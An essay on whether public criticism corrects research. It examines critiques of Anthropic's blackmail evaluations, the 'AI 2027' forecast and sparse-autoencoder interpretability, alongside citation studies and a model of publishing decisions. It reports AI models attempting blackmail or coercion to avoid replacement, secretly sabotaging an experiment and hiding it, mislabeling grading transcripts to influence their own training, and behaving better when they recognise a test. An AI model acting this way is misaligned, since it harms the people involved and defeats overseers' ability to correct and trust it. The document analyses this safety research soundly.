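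Summerfield and his coauthors argued that scheming research had similar faults. They said it relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described results in language suited to human minds. They objected to the blackmail scenario because its designers had created an unethical route to the model's goal, blocked the other routes and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the result showed that a model could produce harmful behavior but gave little evidence of how readily it would do so in a less contrived setting.

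Critics suggested testing whether the menacing story matters by giving a model a harmless conflict. For example, a model could be instructed to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. Many scheming experiments have the same structure of two conflicting goals, but nobody would be frightened if the model wavered between desserts. Comparing the blackmail study with such a test would be informative but not decisive, because companies train their models to refuse to harm people even when a goal seems to require it. A model that treats a choice about blackmail like a choice between desserts therefore has a fault worth knowing about.

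Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms do not all apply to every paper, and some do not fit the blackmail study. Anthropic had reported rates as well as anecdotes and had used a control in the server-room scenario. Summerfield and colleagues also describe the researchers as admitting in supplementary materials that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, but Anthropic had said so in the system card and again in its announcement of the larger study.

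Their objection to the language is harder to answer. The announcement described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues replied that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to kneecap anyone offstage. Warning readers that a scenario is unrealistic does not justify the word "intentionally", because a model that is playing a part could also attempt blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

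The blogger nostalgebraist was much harsher, calling the research "deeply, offensively unserious work". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied politely and at length. According to thezvi, he defended the study as an existence proof, meaning it aimed to find at least one situation in which safety training failed. He accepted that the model might be continuing what it took for fiction, but said Anthropic did not want Claude to blackmail people in fiction either. The LessWrong post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests on similar grounds, saying they are not meant to show a model's most common behavior.

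This defense supports the claim that safety training does not reliably prevent blackmail, because one good example is enough to establish that, but it does not justify treating 96 percent as a forecast.

Nostalgebraist also rewrote the scenario to look more like ordinary office life. In the new version, the company was making a routine decision to switch a product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and the employees behaved more professionally. Claude attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried in some way to prevent the switch, for example by telling other employees about the affair. Nostalgebraist had not expected this and found it more alarming than Anthropic's results.

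The next test concerned an instruction in the system prompt that told the model to analyze what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction made a great difference in one of the new, milder versions of the scenario. When nostalgebraist deleted it, Claude made no attempt to save itself in any of ten runs. But both nostalgebraist and Lynch reported that the blackmail persisted without the instruction in Anthropic's more extreme original scenario. This productive criticism was possible because Anthropic had released its code and prompts.

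### The headlines and the cost of disclosure

News outlets covered the system card almost immediately. Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) on May 23, and Fortune (2025) followed a day later. Both said the scenario was fictional. After the larger study, Nolan (2025) reported the highest figure, a 96% blackmail rate when models' goals or existence were threatened, under a headline that did not mention a simulation.

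Some public anger concerned Anthropic's motives. One online commenter accused the company of repeatedly staging a Hollywood plot, putting a gun in the room and acting shocked when the robot fired it, to argue that nobody else should have the technology. Another thought the study of 16 models was partly a reaction to earlier headlines, which had made blackmail look like a problem with Claude alone. That is plausible, since the new results showed Google's model with a blackmail rate one percentage point below that of Anthropic's.

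Anthropic may have been punished for its openness. The system card even disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. A company that never ran the blackmail test, or ran it without publishing the results, would have avoided such headlines. Critics also took much of their evidence from Anthropic, including the fact that the scenario offered no ethical way out.

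But bad publicity is a fairly mild punishment unless it changes what a company does, and Anthropic kept publishing such results. Several critics also objected to something other than disclosure. Summerfield and colleagues wanted researchers to release more information about how often a behavior occurs, and the angry commenter disliked how Anthropic had constructed the story.

Anthropic also wanted attention, at least according to a member of its alignment-science team. The employee told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk of misaligned AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

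The employee's remark is a substantial concession to the critics. If the employee is right, Anthropic chose the scenario at least partly for its emotional effect and has little reason to object that journalists found it dramatic. The remark is not an admission that anyone faked or misreported the results. It also doesn't contradict Hubinger, because the same experiment can expose a failure of training and give a politician a memorable story. But an experiment meant for people outside the field is harder to convey accurately, since they are likely to remember the blackmail and forget that the testers had removed the alternatives.

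### David Sacks and the 200 revisions

Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, as saying on American television in 2026 that every model in the study had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail scenario, however, the researchers had given the models access to the emails.

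David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, discussed such claims on the same program. He called the study irresponsible and said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline-grabbing result. He also said that blackmail was the only logical outcome of the scenario, that the model was following a form of instruction, and that nobody had seen such behavior in the wild a year later. The word "irresponsible" carries more weight from a presidential adviser than from a blogger, though Sacks did not threaten the company in his reported remarks.

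When the study came out, Lynch volunteered that he had elicited blackmail from Claude "after iterating hundreds of prompts", which is consistent with the figure of more than 200. He explained that getting models to blackmail anyone "wasn't trivial". He and his colleagues had to make the chief executive unreachable, have employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set an imminent deadline.

The 200 revisions do not by themselves discredit the result, because the researchers used them to find a scenario that reliably produced blackmail. Suppose instead that a model attempted blackmail at random in 1 percent of runs, whatever the prompt. Someone who ran 200 prompts once each would have an 87 percent chance of seeing blackmail at least once, and could present a fluke as a discovery. But if they ran the prompt that produced it another 100 times, they would expect to see blackmail about once,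 not 96 times.

A behavior that takes hundreds of attempts to produce is less likely to arise by accident, so the difficulty of the search is evidence about risk. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how long it takes people to elicit a behavior, to indicate how likely it is in the real world. An exact count of attempts, with the failed prompts, would have been more informative than either man's figure.

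Lynch was surprised that prompts he had developed for Claude also worked unchanged on the other companies' models. That result makes it less likely that the researchers had found a quirk of one model. It does not fully answer Sacks, since a story that leads one model toward blackmail could do the same to others if they learned from similar fiction.

Sacks was wrong that blackmail was the only logical result. The models could always have accepted replacement, and in 16 percent of the runs in the system card, Claude Opus 4 did not attempt blackmail. Sacks was right that the prompts pushed the models to pursue their goals, but nobody instructed them to threaten Kyle.

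His remark about real cases matched Anthropic's own statement in June 2025. At least one related incident has occurred since then. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion but not blackmail, because the agent did not threaten to reveal a secret.

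### Anthropic's later training and tests

Anthropic's most direct follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), tried to explain the behavior and train it away. It concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, most of this training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the text used in its initial training, and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

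In this explanation, Anthropic accepted much of what the critics had said about role-playing but, unlike them, treated the role-playing as a fault it could correct.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 percent. The researchers then matched this result with a set about one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI instead advised users about the users' own dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the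 blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Training a model on situations that resemble a famous test can also make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A company under public pressure over one alarming number could easily lower it without fixing the wider problem.

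Even a rate of zero may partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces when it recognizes a test. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent. Better training may therefore have improved the model's behavior more in scenarios it recognizes as tests than in others. Kutasov and colleagues checked their models in a broader range of simulated situations, but they say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss.

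Lynch and his coauthors also created new scenarios for the summer 2026 report, which Anthropic published on its *Alignment Science Blog*. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment at its own company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it concealed what it had done. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although many interfered openly.

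The new tests address some problems that critics raised in 2025. The report separates harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from misalignment, in which it acts against the user's instructions. Summerfield and colleagues had complained that earlier papers blurred the difference between scheming and following instructions. Lynch and his coauthors also based one scenario on the matplotlib incident, which partly addresses another of nostalgebraist's complaints, that the blackmail story did not resemble any situation likely to arise in real use. They warn that the rates cannot be used to rank companies, because they searched for interesting failures and tailored some details to particular models.

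Their best controls are in an experiment on AI judges, models that grade other models' behavior. Each judge read a transcript in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label it "compliant" or "noncompliant". The correct label was always "noncompliant". When told that Anthropic would use that label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of its answers. When told instead that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be the ones to train against, its error rate was 3.3 percent. Only the stated consequence changed, so the comparison isolates its effect, as *Lessons from a Chimp* recommends.

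Hubinger wrote his public defense of the blackmail study to answer complaints about its realism. Kutasov and colleagues, however, say Anthropic changed Claude's training because of failures it found in its own audit of Claude Opus 4. The company had published the audit's results before the critics responded to them.

The better controls and more realistic scenarios came after the criticism, but the evidence that the criticism led to them is circumstantial. Robert Kirk, a coauthor of the 2026 report, works at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* also came from researchers at the institute, but Kirk was not among them, and the institute routinely tests AI models, so his involvement may be unrelated to the criticism. Hubinger had told nostalgebraist that Anthropic was already working on more realistic tests, so some of these improvements would probably have come anyway.

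Anthropic's researchers made few changes to their language. The 2026 report states that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, but it still defines misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation". Summerfield and colleagues had asked researchers to use that kind of wording only with great caution.

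## Whether public criticism corrects research

For public criticism to correct a piece of research, someone has to find an error and report it publicly, other people have to confirm it, and the author or readers have to act on it. Any of these steps can fail, and each is easy to confuse with something less useful. Criticism can also improve papers that nobody criticizes, if it makes later authors more careful.

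| Step | Good evidence that it happened | What can look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds an error | The critic identifies a wrong number, a faulty line of code or a claim the data don't support | The critic dislikes an assumption or the topic |
| Others verify it | People with no stake in the dispute repeat the check and get the same answer | Many people agree without checking |
| The author or readers take it up | The author changes the work, or later papers stop relying on the claim | The author thanks the critic and changes nothing, or the topic goes out of fashion |
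| Later authors take more care | New papers contain fewer errors of that kind than similar papers did before | Authors say they have become more careful |

Public criticism corrects a serious error when critics publish an objection, others confirm it, and people then change how they use the work. If each step succeeded for half of the errors that reached it, criticism would correct one serious error in eight.

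### Errors that draw no published objection

Experts often notice a mistake and publish nothing about it. A post on Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, criticizes a paper for deeply flawed analysis. Most of the scientists qualified to respond to the paper chose not to, even after someone pointed it out to them. The post suggests that some experts are too busy with paid work, while others fear that a rebuttal will raise the paper's citation count or think that hardly anyone reads papers.

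Journals also make criticism harder to publish. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 leading journals. Only 63 percent accepted critiques of papers they had published, and those often set limits on length and timing, typically about 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. Among some 2,000 articles from journals that accepted critiques, fewer than 2 percent had one attached. Authors replied to 44 of the critiques, and in 41 replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely right, but it is unlikely that nearly all were.

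LessWrong and similar forums have no such limits. The critique of "AI 2027" described below was almost as long as the original document, which would have made it too long for an ordinary letters page.

### Citations after a rebuttal or a failed replication

The best-known study of what happens after a paper is rebutted comes from fisheries science. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011) followed seven prominent papers that other scientists had rebutted. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that researchers had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. The average original received 17 times as many citations a year as the average rebuttal.

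Banobi and her colleagues also scored each citing paper on how far it accepted the original's conclusions. Authors who cited a rebuttal moved, on average, from full support (a score of five) to neutrality (three). This shift is substantial and suggests that the larger problem was that so few authors had read the rebuttals, though Banobi and her colleagues thought it showed how little influence rebuttals have. About 8 percent of the papers that cited a rebuttal misread it as support for the original.

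The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on?* (2011) called the study interesting but small, and pointed out that all seven papers had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Papers in those journals collect many citations whether or not they are rebutted. Without similar, unrebutted papers for comparison, the study couldn't show how many citations the seven would have received if they hadn't been rebutted.

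Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, made that comparison on a much larger scale. They collected more than 3,000 critical letters, each written to dispute a particular paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and a group of physics journals. Where possible, they matched each criticized paper with one that had drawn no letter, from the same journal, period and field and with about as many citations. Over the next three years, the citations of the criticized papers grew about as fast as those of their matches. Only the criticized papers in the physics journals did slightly better, and the difference was too small to rely on.

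Chen and colleagues compared the five years before a critical letter with the five years after it, and found no difference between lead authors whose papers were criticized and similar researchers in how much they published or how often others cited them.

Chen and colleagues think most readers of a criticized article never see the letter criticizing it. In the general journals, only about 10 percent of the papers that cited a criticized article in the first few years also cited the letter, and that share fell over time. In the physics journals, the share was about 15 percent. Researchers who cited both tended to work on closely related topics, so a biologist who uses a result from geology is unlikely to hear that geologists dispute it.

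Weak letters could also explain the result. Chen and colleagues read a sample of the letters and found that only 65 percent of those in *PNAS* were real criticism, the lowest share among the three general journals. But the results were much the same in *Nature* and *Science*, whose letters more often contained new work such as partial replications.

A failed replication is usually stronger evidence against a paper than a letter is, yet it barely affects citations. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, studied four psychology findings that large replications had contradicted. The originals then received slightly fewer favorable citations and slightly more unfavorable ones, and most papers that cited an original did not mention the replication. Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed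 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that could have arisen by chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers citing the originals also cited the replication attempt.

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found no evidence in any of six analyses for the suspicion that papers that fail to replicate attract more citations than sound ones. The analyses gave conflicting results on whether a successful replication brings a paper more citations.

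Citations are a poor measure of belief, as Branch (2013) demonstrated in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*. He examined 664 papers that had cited a 2006 article by Boris Worm and colleagues. The article was notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, but only 11 percent of the citing papers mentioned the projection. A scientist who stopped believing the projection after reading the rebuttals could sensibly have kept citing the article for its other findings, and the citation count would have been the same.

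The 2048 projection drew ten rebuttals, three of them by Hilborn. Worm and Hilborn then met for a discussion on National Public Radio, found that they agreed more than they had thought, and wrote a joint paper about how fisheries recover. The rebuttals probably helped bring them together, and their collaboration was a correction that counting citations to the 2006 article could not have detected.

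These studies show that publishing a correct objection in a reputable venue is often not enough to get the research corrected. Most of the criticism they examined had passed an editor, and much of it was presumably polite, so they can't show whether harsher criticism would have worked better.

There is less evidence that criticism makes later authors more careful. Schiavone (2022), in *Social and Personality Psychology in the Wake of a Crisis*, asked researchers in those fields about articles from 2010, just before the replication crisis, and articles from a decade later. The researchers thought the newer work was better in many ways, and they may be right, but Schiavone warns against declaring the crisis over without direct measurements, such as changes in sample size. Even a measured improvement would have several possible causes, because failed replications, new journal policies and angry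 blog posts all came in the same decade.

### The critique of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and soon afterwards takes over the economy. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Unlike most such stories, it came with research supplements and code, and the group presented it as a serious forecast.

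titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined one of the supplements that June. He is a blogger and computational physicist who had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but changed his mind as it kept spreading. The supplement estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

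One of the supplement's methods relied on time horizons. An AI system has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. METR, which tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

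The consequences of this assumption are easy to miss. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. Over the same 45 months, an ordinary exponential curve with a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months would double ten times, from 15 minutes to 256 hours. titotal worked out the general formula,

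H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, and t the time since the start. The curve reaches infinity when t equals T₀/α, whatever the value of H₀. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave the middle of 2026 as the likeliest date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

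titotal accepted that a curve with an absurd endpoint can be a reasonable approximation over a short period. He objected that the forecasters had given almost no reason to choose this one. Several other curves fitted the few available data points about equally well, and he drew six whose predictions ranged from superhuman coders within a year to none at all.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of "AI 2027", replied in the discussion of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. They thanked its author, titotal, and gave him $500 under a program that pays people for finding mistakes. They accepted most of his specific corrections but rejected his overall verdict.

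| What titotal alleged | How Lifland and Kokotajlo replied |
|---|---|
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Agreed, apologized and promised to fix it in future |
| An argument for faster growth, based on shorter delays before companies release models, actually pointed to slower growth | Agreed to remove it |
| The write-up implied that a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, fed into the simulation, when the forecasters had chosen the dates themselves | Promised to explain this, and said the model might be better without that step, but defended adjusting data by judgment |
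| The "exponential" version also grew faster than exponentially, because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research | Promised to make this clear |
| The model implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster than in 2022, when one forecaster's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent | Had not had time to examine it |
| The superexponential curve had little evidence behind it | Conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought growth of this general kind was plausible |

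The public discussion also corrected the critique. titotal had called the RE-Bench passage a falsehood, partly because he thought the write-up had left out a key parameter. The parameter was in a table he had overlooked. He apologized and withdrew the word "falsehood", but maintained that the passage was misleading.

Other people had already checked parts of the model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praised the critique, was written by someone who had explored the code earlier and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious. That person had missed several of the other problems, even though the whole program was only about 300 lines long.

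The effect on the forecast itself is harder to establish. Lifland had put an updated model on the website by June 8, eleven days before titotal published his critique. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and it treated the 10 percent figure as uncertain instead of fixed. titotal had been writing to the team for weeks by then, so his questions may have contributed, but Lifland may have been planning the changes anyway. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and the updated model gave it a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent.

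Perhaps the most important correction concerned how readers understood the forecast. A commenter complained that the graphs looked like extrapolations of data when they mostly expressed the forecasters' intuitions. Lifland agreed that the supplement didn't prominently explain how much it depended on parameters the forecasters had chosen themselves. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because he feared that readers outside his community would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The disclaimer mattered more than the mislabeled graph if rigor means claiming no more than the evidence supports.

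titotal was harsh in places. He put the word "bad" in his title and objected to people "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research". But he had obtained many of the concessions before any of this was public. He told Scott Alexander, who had written the story, that a graph carried the wrong label, and Alexander fixed it. Lifland read a draft of the critique for factual errors and agreed to several changes. By titotal's account the team was helpful and kind throughout.

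Unlike the correspondence, publication produced a detailed reply, the exchange about a disclaimer, and the authors' admission that their median might move. These results depended on titotal's thoroughness and on having an audience, so a post with the same equations and a neutral title would probably have achieved most of them. Lifland may have taken the draft more seriously because he could see how damaging it would be, but a draft proving that a popular graph did not come from the model would have been damaging even without the word "bad".

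### The criticism of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that researchers train to make a language model's internal activity easier to understand. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one recognizable idea. The autoencoder converts this list into a combination of a few "latents" from a much larger set, then uses them to approximate the original list. Researchers hoped each latent would represent one concept, which would let them see which concepts a model was using and perhaps detect harmful plans.

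In May 2024 Anthropic published a paper applying SAEs to one of its large models. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper posted a critical response the same day. He had made predictions about what the paper would achieve and judged that it fell short of them. The paper had many striking examples but did not demonstrate that SAEs were better than other methods for a practical task. Casper praised some of the experiments, but suggested that "safety washing" (doing research to look concerned about safety) might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

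Casper also worried that publicity about such research misled people in government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. A reader who agreed with most of the post thought it unfair to blame Anthropic, whose researchers had said plainly that much work remained. Casper called the objection basically fair, but suggested that researchers might try to make their claims harder to misuse.

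Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a narrower criticism that didn't discuss anyone's motives. When researchers replace a model's internal activity with an SAE's reconstruction of it, the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq estimated that it usually performs no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the decline on a scale that made it look small. One researcher replied that he basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, thought the point seemed true but that the conversion to computing power was difficult. He added that nobody really knew how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

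In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting users who were asking a model for something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers from labeled examples. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

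The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of its training examples. But the ordinary probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, while a classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. With about 20 latents it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and additional training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

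SAEs were useful only in helping the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team cleaned up the data before making the main comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes. But the team thought it could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several apparent successes of SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that its results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. This work was not fully independent of Smith and colleagues' project, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan took part in both. Smith and colleagues also cited negative results from other groups on different tasks. They did not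 think their own experiment was enough to justify a change of direction, but the combined evidence persuaded them to give SAE research a lower priority.

By December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues had gone further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and toward problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited as an example an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model recognizes when it is being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

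Anthropic changed direction more slowly. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as "a valuable tool" in June. On December 3, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had largely shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey first cited new needs. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company wanted to know why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could learn less by reading it.

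In 2024, Casper asked for much the same comparison that Google DeepMind's researchers made the following year. This doesn't show that his criticism caused the experiments, though it does make it look prescient. Smith and colleagues explained that they needed a practical test because they had invested heavily in SAEs and had no independent way of knowing which concepts a model really uses. Testing a new method against a simple one is also standard practice in machine learning. The link between Casper's post and Anthropic's decision is even weaker, since the decision came two and a half years later and Lindsey had newer reasons for it.

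The charge of safety washing contributed even less, since Google DeepMind's experiment would have given the same result whatever Anthropic's motives were. People who worked on SAEs quickly agreed with Bushnaq's polite, technical criticism, but it did not immediately persuade them to stop either. Their priorities seem to have changed because of a series of experiments in which simpler methods did as well as SAEs or better. Researchers who had hoped SAEs would win ran some of these experiments.

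Researchers may change their views on SAEs again. The original case for SAEs was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so another network is needed to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that this was a misreading. He says the early evidence convinced him too, but his working hypothesis is now that much of the apparent muddle came from flaws in an early image model and weak tools for studying it. He reports that almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, while at least 99 percent are in a version with ordinary design improvements. If he is right, earlier critics correctly identified poor results but not their main cause.

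### The argument that harshness draws attention

The citation studies support a good argument for harsh criticism. If corrections fail mainly because hardly anyone sees them, a rude critic with many readers may correct more errors than a polite one with few. Rudeness would only need to make the criticism more visible, not more persuasive.

*Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) classified AI papers by whether they mainly improved on existing methods or criticized them. The critical papers received more citations than the average paper from the same year, and the most critical received even more. But well-known researchers wrote a disproportionate share of the critical papers, and their work might have attracted more citations anyway. A paper can also criticize a method without being harsh about it.

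Two critiques of "AI 2027" on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers overlap with those of LessWrong, offer a rough comparison. titotal's critique had a score of 286. OscarMDavies's *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, whose title was if anything more accusatory, had a score of 18. It complained that the forecast cited papers that did not support its claims. A commenter there linked to titotal's post and thought its criticisms seemed much more concerning. The posts differed in many other ways, including their authors' reputations, so the scores can't isolate the effect of tone, but they do suggest that a harsh title is not enough to hold people's attention when the substance seems thin.

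Harsh criticism can also lead people to argue about its tone when they could be checking equations. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of his work, but spent a section on his presentation and argued that readers would have understood his disagreement without the word "bad" in the title. In a comment on that response, someone who had helped make "AI 2027" called it crude to describe the thing you are arguing against as simply bad. Others defended the title, partly because an accurate summary of so many different objections would have been impossibly long.

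Critics have compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a famous demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately omitted a standard statistical correction. At least one person outside the field heard about the comparison and asked on LessWrong how seriously to take it. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, this person doubted that so many talented researchers could have been wrong. One reply came from someone who had not changed their mind much, but who had not looked at the new papers in detail. The comparison drew attention but gave an outsider no way to judge the evidence.

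Criticism also has to reach the people who believed the original claim. Chen and colleagues found that critical letters get far fewer mentions on social media and in the news than the papers they dispute, and that papers which attract letters tend to be widely read already. "AI 2027" fits that pattern, since titotal wrote about it because it had gone viral. A sharper title might have brought him more readers on the forums already debating the forecast, but it would have done little to reach people who had seen the story on YouTube and never visited those forums. A correction on the "AI 2027" website could reach more of them, though it would depend on the authors' cooperation, which titotal already had.

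Harsh criticism is easier to justify when authors ignore an accurate private message and the journal or website refuses to add a correction. A critic may then have no way to warn readers except to complain loudly in public. Neither of these disputes was like that, because the AI Futures Project answered titotal's messages and paid people to find its mistakes, and Google DeepMind's researchers published the evidence against their own method.

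## Whether public criticism keeps research from being published

An author who expects a hostile reception can improve a paper, publish it as it is, or keep it private. Keeping it private is a loss mainly if the paper is sound. Which papers authors hold back depends partly on whether critics attack the weak ones and partly on how well authors judge their own work.

### A model of the decision to publish

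The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Publishing a paper gives its author 10 units of whatever the author cares about, such as reputation or job prospects, and an attack by critics takes away c units. Critics attack 60 percent of unsound papers and 10 percent of sound ones.

An author who knows a paper is unsound expects to gain 10 − 0.6c by publishing it, and will keep it private once c exceeds 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7. An author who knows a paper is sound expects to gain 10 − 0.1c, and will keep it private only once c exceeds 100. When c is between about 16.7 and 100, fear of critics keeps only the unsound papers from being published.

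Now suppose that critics attack 60 percent of both sound and unsound papers, perhaps because they dislike the topic or the author's employer. Both authors then give up when harshness reaches 16.7, so no level of harshness stops only the unsound work. Critics who are right, however, can be quite harsh in this model before they suppress sound work.

The decision also depends on how much the researcher values publishing. A professor who needs papers to get tenure might value one at 50, and would publish sound work until c reached 500. Someone who posts on a forum in the evenings might value a post at 2, and would stop when c reached 20. The same comments could therefore stop the forum poster from publishing without affecting the professor's decision.

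### Authors who cannot tell whether they are right

Authors often don't know whether their own work is sound. Suppose an author thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her paper is unsound. She expects an attack with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and doesn't publish if c exceeds 40. If every author is equally unsure, they all make the same choice at any given c, so the threat of criticism no longer separates good papers from bad ones.

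Misplaced confidence makes the problem worse. A careful author with a sound paper may put the chance of a serious error at 50 percent, while an overconfident author with an unsound paper may put it at 10 percent. The careful author will publish only if c is below about 29, but the overconfident one will publish until c reaches about 67, so if c is 50, only the unsound paper is published.

An unsure author can also check her work. Suppose the first author, who has 30 percent doubt about her paper, could learn for certain whether it is sound by checking it thoroughly. The table shows her expected gain from making the best choice with and without the check.

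| Cost of an attack (c) | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check | Most she would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

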